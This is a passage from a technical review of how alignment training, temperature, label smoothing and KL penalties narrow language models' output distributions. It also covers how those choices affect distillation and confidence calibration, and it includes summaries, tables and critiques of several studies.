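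Ziaei concludes that DPO compresses the spread, while supervised fine-tuning and GRPO with the accuracy reward barely change it. This conclusion applies only to the extra fine-tuning on survey data. In Tulu 3's general training, supervised fine-tuning halved the spread and DPO restored a little. The contrast is also weak evidence about the methods. The spreads after supervised fine-tuning and DPO differ by only 0.06, on a single model, and GRPO with the accuracy reward barely changed the model or its accuracy. GRPO did improve accuracy when it rewarded answers that were common in the respondent's country, but the spread fell to 0.21. A model maximises that reward by always giving the most common answer.

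The fine-tuned Tulu model kept 70% to 87% of the spread in the five Western countries but only 11% in Nigeria. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the model answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, although Kenyans averaged 3.44 on the ten-point scale. The Llama base model had shown no gap between Western and other countries.

All these figures come from greedy decoding (T = 0), which always picks the most likely answer. Greedy decoding loses spread even in a perfect model, because people with the same description often give different answers. Ziaei estimates that the best single guess for each description would have a ratio of about 0.31. The results at T = 1 are more informative, because a model with accurate probabilities would then reproduce the full spread. Raising T to 1 changed only 3.7% of the fine-tuned Tulu model's answers and moved its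 ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. For the DPO-trained Qwen model, 7.1% of answers changed and the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65.

In the sweep, the two models' own distributions were almost as narrow as their greedy answers, so greedy decoding was not the main cause of the narrowness. The sweep does not show whether a higher temperature could widen those distributions, because Ziaei did not measure the logits or go above T = 1, which leaves a model's distribution unaltered. Suppose every answer were a choice between two options and the more likely one had a probability of 96.3%, which would match Tulu's 3.7%. At T = 2, about 16% of answers would then change, though they might not match people's answers any better. The sweep also left out the supervised model, whose distribution may be wider than its greedy answers suggest.

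Ziaei had slightly more success by sending 5% of the questions to the original Qwen model. This raised Tulu's ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 on the held-out data. Nigeria's rose from 0.13 to 0.36, still far below the human spread.

### Tests above T = 1

Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, did sample at temperatures above T = 1, using open-ended prompts such as "Should I buy a horse?" They grouped a model's answers to each prompt by meaning and recorded the share in the largest group. At T = 1, the median share over 120 prompts was 0.38 for the base version of Qwen2.5 3B and 0.97 for the instruction-tuned version.

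The true difference in content is probably smaller, because the grouping can put answers with the same template together even when their substance differs, and because the base model ran without the chat format. The sample sizes are also unclear. The paper reports eight answers per prompt, which cannot produce a median of 0.97, but 62 out of 64 would. The figures for the two models may be based on different numbers of answers.

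Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 1.5 made the instruction-tuned model's answers somewhat more varied, but lowered their average score by 0.81 points on a ten-point scale, as graded by another language model. Ahmed and Elafifi wanted the variety so that they could sample many answers and keep the most representative one. At T = 1.5, the selected answer scored only 0.17 points higher than a single answer, which is within the noise, and 0.64 points lower than a single answer at T = 1.

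Jang and colleagues also found little benefit at T = 1.5. They had GPT-4o answer 20 opinion questions repeatedly as different kinds of people, and compared its answers with a real survey. The higher temperature reduced the total variation distance between the two by 0.015, while shuffling the answer options and rewording the prompt reduced it by 0.112.

### Why temperature has limits

Changing the temperature never reorders tokens, and *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) uses this as a test. The rank correlation between a distribution and any temperature-rescaled copy of it is exactly 1, so a lower value means the distribution changed in a way that temperature could not have caused. The same test would work for comparing a base model with its aligned version.

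Even when the ranking is right, different prompts can need different temperatures. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it gave A in all 200 draws. Across their prompts, the gap between the top two logits ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 nats. A 70/30 split corresponds to a gap of 0.85 nats, so a gap of 3.75 would need a temperature of 4.4 and a gap of 14 would need about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

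A temperature of 17 would also make the rest of the vocabulary more likely. Suppose B's logit is 14 below A's, and 100,000 other tokens have logits 25 below A's. The combined probability of those other tokens is about one in a million at T = 1 but nearly 1 at T = 17, where the chance of getting either A or B is less than one in 10,000. Someone with the logits could discard everything except A and B before rescaling, but open-ended questions don't have a fixed list of answers to keep.

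Temperature also leaves the support unchanged, meaning the set of tokens with a probability above zero. The softmax gives every token some probability, while most positions in a text allow only a few sensible tokens. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, estimated that on a set of programming problems, about 0.03% of the vocabulary accounted for 90% of the probability at a typical position. They prove a limit on what a high temperature can achieve. If Z is the largest gap between any two logits and K the number of tokens, no token can have a probability above e^(Z/T)/K. For texts of L tokens, this gives

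total probability of acceptable texts ≤ N × (e^(Z/T)/K)^L

where N is the number of acceptable texts. As T rises, the right-hand side falls towards N/K^L, the tiny fraction of all possible token sequences that make acceptable text. The limit is loose at ordinary temperatures, however. With Z = 30 and 0.1% of tokens acceptable at each position, it rules out nothing below about T = 4.3.

Verine and colleagues' analysis of a simpler case and their experiments are more relevant to ordinary use. In the simple case, a model that is already nearly right covers less of the acceptable text once the temperature passes a certain point. On the programming problems, they varied T from 0.2 to 2 for several aligned versions of Llama 3.1 and measured coverage by how much the success rate rose between one attempt and 100. As T rose, coverage improved little or not at all before it fell.

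Because temperature acts on each token separately, small risks add up over a long answer. Suppose one acceptable token has a probability of 99.99% at each position, and 100,000 unacceptable tokens share the other 0.01% equally. An answer of 200 tokens then has a 98% chance of containing no unacceptable token. At T = 1.5, the unacceptable tokens' share rises to 9% at every position, and practically every answer contains at least one. Real distributions have less even tails, so their errors grow more slowly as temperature rises. Label smoothing on tokens makes the tail more even, which makes raising the temperature riskier.

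### What retraining restores

Retraining can restore much more variety than raising the temperature can. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 aligned models to produce random numbers from named mathematical distributions. They used either soft targets, which gave the correct probability of every possible next token, or ordinary next-token training on numbers drawn from the distributions. With either method, the error on new kinds of distribution fell by a median factor of two to four.

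Baldelli and colleagues also tried changing the temperature of the original models. No single temperature matched the retrained models in both the share of valid answers and the fit to the distribution. Even when they chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, only the smallest of the 12 original models beat both of its retrained versions.

The effect extended to requests such as "tell me a random city". For Qwen3 14B, the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability rose from 3.5 to 536 with soft targets and to 194 with sampled numbers. The share of distinct answers among 100 samples rose from 11% to 49% with soft targets and to 36% with sampled numbers. However, many of the retrained models became worse at arithmetic reasoning, and three of the smaller models gave fewer distinct answers than before.

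Successful retraining shows that a model can regain a capacity, but not that the old logits still held the missing probabilities. The training examples contained only numbers, though, so the city names must have come from knowledge already in the network.

Jang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that such knowledge survives. For 100 survey questions, they asked GPT-4o to estimate how the population would answer, instead of answering as one person at a time. The total variation distance from the real results was 0.22 for these estimates, compared with 0.46 for the simulated individuals. So some of the detail missing from the logits when the model answered as an individual was still in the network, and a different prompt could bring it out.

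Supervised fine-tuning can also widen a model's distribution if the examples come from enough different people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared how often two independent answers to the same survey question match. Three of the four aligned models started at 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 human answers, all four had median rates within 10% of the human rate on each of three surveys. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could make a model's answers less varied. The model that began closest to the human rate rose to 2.2 times that rate on one survey before it recovered.

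Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between a model's match rate and people's cannot exceed √KL(p‖q), where p is the human distribution and q is the model's, so a model that fits human answers closely must give answers about as varied as people's. They calculated match rates from the models' probabilities, whereas Ziaei used greedy answers. This difference may explain why supervised fine-tuning looks better in Skobelev and colleagues' study.

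### Rewards and preferences, or regularizers?

Much of the narrowing comes from supervised fine-tuning, which ordinarily has no reward and no KL penalty. It accounts for about 40% of the total change in OLMo-2, nearly 60% in Olmo 3 Instruct and essentially all of it in Olmo 3 Think and Tulu 3. Mistral 7B, whose published training included supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback, went from 0.20 to 0.45 on the test by Jang and colleagues.

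DPO accounts for about 44% of the change in OLMo-2 and a third in Olmo 3 Instruct, but almost none in the other two lines. Reinforcement learning accounts for another 15% in OLMo-2 and 8% in Olmo 3 Instruct. These shares show where the narrowing appeared, and each method might have a different effect if developers used it alone or in another order.

None of these studies attributes a measurable share of the narrowing to output regularizers. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stages had no KL penalty, and the Instruct line still became narrower. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself pushes a model towards a single outcome, and that a KL penalty only opposes this push. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal KL-penalized solution gives some probability to every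 answer the reference model allows, though that probability can be too small to matter in practice.

A KL penalty can still preserve existing narrowness, because the reference model has usually lost much of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning. The penalty's role in DPO is harder to judge, because DPO combines the preferences and the constraint in a single loss, so comparing training stages cannot separate their effects.

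## What does an aligned teacher pass on through its logits?

A student that matches an aligned teacher's logits learns the teacher's distribution after alignment, including the narrowing that alignment caused. Almost no work has tested whether an output regularizer on the teacher makes this worse. No known experiment trains an aligned large language model with and without label smoothing, a confidence penalty or a KL penalty and then compares the students. In the closest tests, which used translation models, smoothing the teacher made only a small difference to the student. Indirect evidence suggests that the choice of divergence in distillation often matters more.

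### Translation teachers with and without label smoothing

In the translation experiment by Chandrasegaran and colleagues, the smoothed teacher's student scored 0.1 to 0.3 BLEU higher than the ordinary teacher's student at low temperatures. The smoothed teacher itself scored 0.3 BLEU higher than the ordinary one (26.75 against 26.46), which could explain the whole difference between the students.

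Mghabbar and Ratnamogan (2020), in *Building a Multi-domain Neural Machine Translation Model using Knowledge Distillation*, reached the opposite conclusion. They wanted a single English-to-French model that could handle several subjects. They fine-tuned a general translation model into four specialist teachers, once with label smoothing and once without, and then trained a student on all four subjects. The student's target weighted the teachers' probabilities at 0.7 and the reference translation at 0.3. The table gives BLEU scores.

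| Subject | Ordinary teacher | Smoothed teacher | Student of ordinary teachers | Student of smoothed teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 58.8 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 56.5 |
| Medical | 58.7 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 50.2 |
| Software | 37.6 | 39.3 | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| Religion | 27.8 | 27.4 | 27.3 | 26.8 |

On average, the student of ordinary teachers scored 1.5 BLEU higher than a model fine-tuned without teachers, and the student of smoothed teachers scored 1.3 higher. (The paper reports gains of 1.55 and 1.45, but its own scores average to these lower figures.) The difference between the two kinds of student was larger with two teachers (gains of 2.0 and 1.3) and with three (1.1 and 0.7).

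Most of this difference tracks the quality of the teachers. The smoothed medical teacher was 5.2 BLEU worse than the ordinary one, and its students were 1.0 to 1.3 worse. The smoothed software teacher was better, and so were its students. This fits Shen and colleagues' proposed rule that a student's performance depends mainly on its teacher's. Only the legal teachers were equally good, and the smoothed one's students scored 0.2 to 0.4 BLEU lower. Each setting has only one score, so a difference that small may be noise.

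Two details of the set-up may also have hidden some of the effect. The student received only each teacher's most likely tokens, not the rare ones that smoothing distorts most. The general model also appears to have been trained with label smoothing of 0.1, in which case the "ordinary" teachers started from a smoothed model.

### Tuning a teacher to help or hinder its students

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, changed language-model teachers on purpose, to control how much a student could learn from them. They call this calibration, but it has nothing to do with matching stated probabilities to how often answers are right. They fine-tuned each teacher by reinforcement learning to maximise

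average reward − β KL(π‖ρ) + η KL(π‖c)

where π is the tuned teacher, ρ the original teacher and c a small model that stands in for the student. The reward is for good answers, and the β term is the usual KL penalty. With η = −1, training pulls the teacher towards the small model, which should make it easier to distil. With η = 1, training pushes it away.

The teachers were Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, tuned against Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. The students were Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives accuracy in percent on mathematics problems (BigMath, level 4), common-sense questions (CSQA) and broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

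| Model | Gemma: maths | Gemma: common sense | Gemma: knowledge | Qwen: maths | Qwen: common sense | Qwen: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 63.9 | 78.6 | 52.8 | 62.5 | 83.7 | 65.5 |
| Teacher tuned to help | 65.6 | 80.4 | 63.1 | 66.3 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Teacher tuned to hinder | 64.9 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 83.9 | 68.3 |
| Student before training | 41.3 | 68.9 | 34.4 | 52.6 | 74.4 | 29.7 |
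| Student, supervised fine-tuning | 48.5 | 70.8 | 36.3 | 46.0 | 74.8 | 44.6 |
| Student of original teacher, forward KL | 48.2 | 70.7 | 38.9 | 46.5 | 74.3 | 45.8 |
| Student of original teacher, reverse KL | 49.5 | 70.5 | 39.2 | 50.2 | 74.0 | 45.7 |
| Student of helpful teacher | 52.3 | 71.0 | 40.0 | 61.5 | 79.2 | 54.6 |
| Student of hindering teacher | 16.5 | 27.6 | 27.5 | 21.5 | 26.3 | 12.3 |

The hindering teachers were slightly more accurate than the originals, but their students' accuracy collapsed. A teacher's accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that its logits are good to learn from.

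On the five tests scored by accuracy, the helpful teachers' students beat the best baseline by 0.2 to 2.8 points for Gemma and by 4 to 11 points for Qwen. These gains are harder to interpret because tuning also rewarded right answers and made the teachers themselves more accurate, by ten points for Gemma on the knowledge test. The hindering teachers had the same reward, so comparing the two tuned versions gives better evidence than the gain over the baselines.

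With 16 attempts per common-sense question, the helpful teacher's students found a right answer less often than some students trained in other ways. The Gemma student found one for 88.8% of questions, against 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The Qwen student found one for 89.2%, against 94.7% after distillation from the original teacher with reverse KL. These common-sense results don't support Zhan and colleagues' statement that the improvement is clearest at 16 attempts. The helpful teacher's students were right more often on a single attempt but answered fewer questions correctly within 16, so their attempts were probably less varied.

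The cause of the collapse is also unclear. Zhan and colleagues point to how often a teacher scores a student's wrong solution above its right one. For Gemma on mathematics, the rate was 22.8% of problems with the original teacher, 18.4% with the helpful one and 38.5% with the hindering one. But for Qwen on the knowledge test, the rate barely changed (47.6% with the original teacher, 47.2% with the hindering one), although the student lost more than 30 points. The average KL divergence between the Qwen student and its teacher hardly changed either, so neither average explains the loss.

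The damage also spread beyond the training subject. Hindering teachers tuned only on mathematics produced students that scored 2% to 10% on the five-option common-sense questions. Random guessing would score 20%, so these students must often have failed to give a valid answer. That fits the repeated phrases and inconsistent answer formats that Zhan and colleagues found in the students' outputs.

These results show how much harm a change in a teacher's distribution can do, but they don't estimate the effect of an ordinary regularizer such as label smoothing, which doesn't push a teacher away from its student. The experiment also shows that a KL penalty towards the original teacher doesn't guarantee useful logits, because the hindering teachers had one too.

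### Aligning before or after distillation

Developers who want a small aligned model often distil a large model first and align the small one afterwards, which is cheaper. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue for the opposite order. Distillation tends to drop rare outputs, and if a desirable behaviour is among them, it will be hard to restore through preference training.

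The ideal KL-penalized solution shows why. It multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. If the desired behaviour has a reward of 1, everything else has a reward of 0, and β = 0.1, the factor for the desired behaviour is about 22,000. A reference probability of one in a thousand then rises to 96%, one in a million to 2%, and one in a billion to 0.002%. Reinforcement learning adds another obstacle, because the model has to produce the behaviour before it can be rewarded.

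Cha and Cho make the stronger claim that the KL penalty grows without limit as the reference probability approaches zero, and that DPO's gradient vanishes for rare preferred answers. But at the start of training, the new model and the reference model are identical, so the penalty is zero and the DPO gradient has its normal size. Later, with β = 0.1, the gradient falls to a fifth of its starting value once the margin reaches 22 nats. A preferred answer that began a trillion times rarer than the rejected one would still be almost 300 times rarer at that point.

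The first test of the argument used mixtures of Gaussians, which here are clusters of points in a plane. The true distribution had eight clusters. A broad model could represent six of them, and a distilled model three or four. One of the eight clusters was the target, and points closer to its centre earned more reward. One procedure aligned the broad model and then distilled it, while the other distilled first and then aligned. Both produced models of the same size.

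Across 20 runs per setting, aligning before distilling gave higher rewards and placed more points near the target than distilling first in nearly every setting. This held for the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO, and for DPO. Even before alignment, the six-cluster model produced more than twice as many points in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster model. With a strong KL penalty, distilling first sometimes covered the true distribution better, but it did so by spreading probability widely and missing the target.

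The second test used SmolLM2, a family of small open language models. Cha and Cho sampled ten million texts from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, each beginning with "The", and trained a 360-million-parameter model on them. They then sampled from that model at T = 0.95 to train a distilled model with 135 million parameters. They used a text's probability under another small model, trained on samples at T = 0.8, as the reward.

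With PPO, aligning the 360-million-parameter model before distilling it gave better results on reward, closeness to the target and coverage of the original distribution. With DPO, this order gave better results on reward and closeness to the target but slightly worse coverage. Each result is an average of three runs.

The language-model test is stronger evidence for the recommended order than for the explanation. Sampling at T = 0.8 favours common outputs, so the reward favoured text that was already likely, and neither procedure had to recover a rare behaviour. Aligning first also meant aligning a model more than twice as large, and size alone might account for part of the advantage.

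The argument still gives a reason to keep low-probability outputs until alignment is finished, since a reward can only select from what the model can produce. Low-temperature sampling makes these outputs rarer. If one token is 500 times as likely as another, sampling at T = 0.95 makes it about 690 times as likely, and T = 0.8 makes it about 2,400 times as likely. Label smoothing instead raises rare tokens to a minimum probability, but it raises nonsense tokens to the same minimum.

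The distillation method also matters. SmolLM2's students learned from sampled text, and ten million samples will usually contain no example of an answer rarer than one in ten million. A student that matches logits can learn about such an answer even if the teacher never produces it. But if the teacher is aligned before distillation, the student copies a teacher that alignment has already narrowed.

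### Hard tokens and easy tokens

Müller and colleagues asked whether a smoothed teacher gives an image classifier anything that label smoothing alone does not. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* examines a similar question for ordinary teachers in language-model pretraining. Its main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. The teachers had between 0.7 and 8 billion parameters. All were base models, and distillation used T = 1. The best combination of teacher and weight on its outputs lowered the student's perplexity by 4.3% on new text from the same source as the training data and by 8.9% on other collections.

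The study grouped about 500,000 tokens by the entropy of predictions from a model trained without a teacher, to see where the gains came from. Distillation improved perplexity by 0% to 1% on easy tokens, where that model was fairly certain, and by 4% to 12% on the hardest tokens, where stronger teachers produced larger gains.

The study contrasts this with label smoothing. It assumes that smoothing helps each token in proportion to log V − H, the gap between the highest entropy possible with a vocabulary of V tokens and the prediction's actual entropy, H. That quantity is largest for easy tokens, so the two profiles slope in opposite directions, and the study concludes that distillation is not a form of label smoothing.

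The study measured only the distillation profile. It trained no model with label smoothing, and the formula is a poor substitute for doing so. The formula, log V − H, equals KL(p‖u), the divergence from the uniform distribution that the confidence penalty reduces. It measures how far a prediction is from uniform, not whether moving it closer would help. A confident, correct prediction scores highest, but smoothing makes it worse. The same appendix even states earlier that smoothing should help tokens of all difficulties equally. The distillation measurements are enough to show that distillation does more than soften every prediction by the same amount, but where label smoothing helps a language model is still an open question.

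The study also sorted tokens by whether the correct token was among the teacher's top ten predictions and whether it was among the top ten of the model trained without a teacher.

| Correct token in the top ten of | Share of tokens | Change in the student's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | about 68% | about 0 |
| Teacher only | 2–5% | 30–40% better |
| Untaught model only | 2–4% | 55–65% worse |
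| Neither | about 23% | about 10% better |

Some of the large changes are probably regression to the mean, because the sorting selects tokens on which one model happened to do unusually well or badly. The last row is the most relevant to regularizers. The student improved even where the teacher's ten best guesses were all wrong, which suggests that the lower-ranked probabilities carried useful information.

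In *Distilling What Matters*, Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) distilled a seven-billion-parameter model into one with three billion. The median gain was 4% where the teacher was confident and only 0.5% where it was uncertain. This seems to be the reverse of the pretraining study's finding, but the two are compatible because that study measured difficulty for the student and this one measured uncertainty in the teacher. A teacher helps most with tokens that are hard for the student but that the teacher predicts confidently.

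### How the divergence sets the student's entropy

The student's entropy depends on both the teacher and how the developer measures the student's distance from it. Forward KL, KL(teacher‖student), weights disagreements by the teacher's probabilities, while reverse KL, KL(student‖teacher), weights them by the student's. Both have the same solution if the student can match the teacher exactly, but a smaller student usually can't.

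Suppose a teacher completes "She drank a cup of" differently in the morning and in the evening, and the student is too small to tell the two contexts apart, so it must give the same distribution for both. Minimizing forward KL gives the ordinary average of the teacher's two distributions, and minimizing reverse KL gives their geometric average, rescaled to sum to 1.

| | Teacher, morning | Teacher, evening | Forward-KL student | Reverse-KL student |
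|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| coffee | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| cocoa | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Entropy | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.58 |

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove that the forward-KL result is general. Multiplying all of a student's logits by the same factor is equivalent to changing its temperature. Once training has reached an optimum, no such factor can lower the loss any further, so its derivative is zero:

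average of Σⱼ (sⱼ − tⱼ)zⱼ = 0

Here s is the student's distribution, t the teacher's and z the student's logits. The average logit is therefore the same whether t or s supplies the weights. Since log sⱼ is zⱼ minus a constant for each context, the student's cross-entropy with the teacher must equal the student's own entropy. Cross-entropy is also the teacher's entropy plus the KL divergence, so on average

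H(student) = H(teacher) + KL(teacher‖student)

In the example, 0.95 is 0.72 plus a remaining divergence of 0.23. Ordinary next-token training is a special case where the data replace the teacher, so a fully trained model's entropy should equal its loss. Zucchet and Linderman found that the two closely matched in the OLMo 2 models after pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning.

Reverse KL has no such guarantee. It usually lowers entropy, but in a small simulated language model it raised entropy when the teacher's distribution was very flat or the student had too many contexts to learn.

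They also tested aligned teachers, distilling Qwen3-Instruct models into a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it with every teacher. Training on the student's own text also gave higher entropy than training on the teacher's text, but this effect was two to three times smaller than the effect of KL direction. Each result comes from a single run.

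A developer could therefore use forward KL to offset some of an aligned teacher's narrowness, as measured by entropy. But the added entropy would not bring back the answers that alignment suppressed. In the example, the forward-KL student is less certain only because it confuses morning with evening. If alignment had removed "cocoa" from both of the teacher's distributions, the student would not recover it under either divergence.

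### Top tokens and truncated logits

Many students never see the teacher's full distribution. In the most restrictive case, the student trains only on the teacher's top token. That token is "tea" in both contexts above, so the student would learn to answer "tea" every time and would learn nothing about coffee, however much data it saw.

Training on tokens sampled from the teacher is less damaging, because over many samples the average target is the full distribution. But the student usually sees only one sampled token per context and has to infer the rest from similar passages. Zhan and colleagues derive a related result for students that train on their own samples with a loss over whole answers. At each step, the update to each token the student didn't choose doesn't depend on the teacher's probability for that token. They describe the information about alternatives as completely discarded,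 which is true for a single sample, but with enough samples the average update is still correct. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, using the full distribution instead of the sampled token improved results by two to three percentage points.

A common compromise is to keep only the teacher's k most likely tokens. Suppose the teacher gives "tea" 0.6, "coffee" 0.3, "cocoa" 0.05 and everything else 0.05, and the developer keeps the top two. One method rescales each model's probabilities for those two tokens to sum to 1. The loss then doesn't depend on how much probability the student gives to all other tokens. Another method adds a single "other" category with a probability of 0.1. The student learns that total, but not that half of it belongs to "cocoa".

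Early in training in Zucchet and Linderman's simulation, the effect on entropy depended on whether they kept the student's or the teacher's top tokens. When they kept the student's, rescaling left entropy roughly unchanged, while using the "other" category raised it as k fell. They saw the same pattern when they trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on chemistry questions, where the teacher was a copy of the model that had seen extra feedback. Accuracy varied by a few percentage points across these and other settings, as long as entropy didn't collapse.

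Part of the tail may not be worth copying. Zhan and colleagues found that when they compared teacher and student over the whole vocabulary, common tokens such as "the" and the comma contributed a disproportionate share of the divergence, even where they made no sense in context. This did not happen when they compared only the most likely tokens. Dropping the tail may therefore barely lower scores on ordinary tests, but it removes the rare outputs that Cha and Cho want to preserve.

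Truncation also changes how much teacher smoothing matters. Token smoothing mainly distorts the unlikely tokens, so if the developer keeps only the top tokens and rescales them, the student gets almost the same targets as from an unsmoothed teacher. If the developer instead groups the remaining tokens into an "other" category, the student also learns the extra probability (a tenth, for α = 0.1) that smoothing spreads over the vocabulary. A teacher that has memorised its fine-tuning examples is an exception, since smoothing can then distort even its second most likely token.

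### How large are these effects?

Sengupta and colleagues give the best data on how the choice of divergence affects distillation. They distilled five teacher-student pairs on instruction-following data and scored the students by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference answers. Students trained with reverse KL scored higher than those trained with forward KL in four pairs and lower in one. The table compares these differences with the effects of changing the teacher.

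| Change | Effect on the student | Relative to the student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing a translation teacher (Chandrasegaran and colleagues, T = 1 to 3) | +0.1 to +0.3 BLEU | about 1% or less |
| Smoothing specialist translation teachers (Mghabbar and Ratnamogan) | −1.3 to +1.1 BLEU | up to 3% |
| The same, where the teachers were equally good | −0.4 to −0.2 BLEU | under 1% |
| Reverse KL instead of forward KL (Sengupta and colleagues) | −1.0 to +4.1 ROUGE-L | 3% to 18% |
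| Tuning the teacher to hinder distillation (Zhan and colleagues) | −6 to −48 points of accuracy | 30% to 75% |

The rows use different tasks and measures, so only large differences between them are informative. In most of these experiments, the divergence had several times as large an effect as smoothing. Its effect was smallest, at 0.5 ROUGE-L, for the two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, the only pair in which both models were already aligned.

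These scores all measure the quality of typical answers. A student could match them all and still lose the teacher's rare outputs, so the small effect of smoothing in translation is weak evidence about the tail of the distribution.

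## Can uncertainty still be read from a regularized or aligned model?

Uncertainty can usually still be read from these models, but the probability of the chosen answer is often no longer the best measure of it. Label smoothing makes an image classifier's confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, although a rescaling that uses all the logits restores most of the ranking. Alignment tends to make language models overconfident. Label smoothing and further fine-tuning can both reduce this overconfidence, but the studies that tested label smoothing on language models did not check whether confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones.

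### Calibration error and ranking

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% for random ranking and 100% for perfect ranking.

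Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| Model | Confidence | Questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 50 | 36 |
| A | 68% | 50 | 34 |
| B | 99% | 60 | 60 |
| B | 90% | 40 | 10 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is only 52%. Model B has an ECE of 27% and an AUROC of 93%. If a user accepted only the more confident group of answers from each model, 14 of the 50 accepted from A would be wrong, and none of the 60 accepted from B would be.

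Model B's calibration is also easy to repair. A developer with labelled examples can replace its 99% confidence scores with 100% and its 90% scores with 25%, which brings the ECE to zero and keeps the ranking. Changing model A's scores this way would not fix its ranking, because its confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. A developer can repair poor ranking only if something else in the outputs separates them.

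A language model can also have worse calibration than another model but more informative confidence scores. *Chinese Decision* (2026) describes three models that make decisions in a single pass. The largest, with four billion parameters, had a higher ECE than the smaller ones, but its confidence best separated correct decisions from errors, even after adjusting for its higher accuracy. When it withheld the least confident 20% of hard decisions, it was right on 94.7% of the rest, compared with 92.5% for the smallest model.

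### Better calibration, worse ranking

Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, measured both properties in image classifiers. They compared ordinary training with label smoothing, the confidence penalty and two other methods. The table gives some of their results in percent.

| Dataset and network | ECE, ordinary | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, confidence penalty | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, label smoothing | AUROC, confidence penalty |
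|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 90.9 | 76.0 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 93.8 | 73.5 | 93.6 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 87.0 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 86.8 | 85.1 | 86.4 |

Label smoothing lowered AUROC in every row, by 15 to 20 points on CIFAR-10, and did not always improve calibration. The confidence penalty harmed the ranking much less. Singh and colleagues suspect that they used a weak penalty, but it also gave lower calibration error than label smoothing on birds and ImageNet, so weakness is not the whole explanation.

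The damage was greatest where the network fitted its training images almost perfectly. Ordinary training reached 99.99% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.9% on ImageNet. This pattern is consistent with the loss of within-class variation, because a network that gives nearly the same output for every image it calls an airplane will be about as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers.

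Singh and colleagues also show why ECE can miss this damage. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. A regularizer can then reduce the error by lowering all the confidences, whatever happens to the ranking. (They go on to derive a formula linking ECE to AUROC, but it confuses the network's accuracy with the accuracy of a threshold rule for detecting its mistakes.)

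### Why smoothing disturbs the ranking

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trace the problem to the training gradient on each logit, which is the probability minus the target. Smoothing changes an ordinary target of y to (1 − α)y + α/K, which adds

y − [(1 − α)y + α/K] = α(y − 1/K)

to the gradient. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive value is an extra downward push on the logit.

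For the class that the network predicts, y is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The extra push is α(1 − 1/K) in one case and −α/K in the other. Averaging over similar photographs, where the prediction is wrong with probability P(error), gives

extra push = α(1 − P(error) − 1/K)

Suppose a network gives its top class a probability of 0.8 on two photographs, but the chance of error is 0.05 on the first and 0.6 on the second. With α = 0.1 and K = 1,000, smoothing's downward push on the top logit is about 0.095 for the first and about 0.040 for the second. The prediction more likely to be wrong can therefore end up with the higher confidence.

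This would not happen if the network fitted its targets exactly, because the top probabilities for the two photographs would then be 0.855 and 0.360, in the right order. The argument also describes a pressure during training, not the final result. But the trained networks showed the expected pattern. Among test predictions with the same top probability, a smoothed ResNet-50 had higher top logits when it was wrong than when it was right. Without smoothing, the two groups had similar top logits.

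### One error in a hundred

In selective classification, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (a network built on the same architecture as most language models) on ImageNet, varying only the smoothing strength α within each design. Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when the networks answered every input, but raised it at lower coverage. When the error rate among answers was limited to 1%, every smoothed network had close to zero coverage, because too many of its most confident predictions were wrong.

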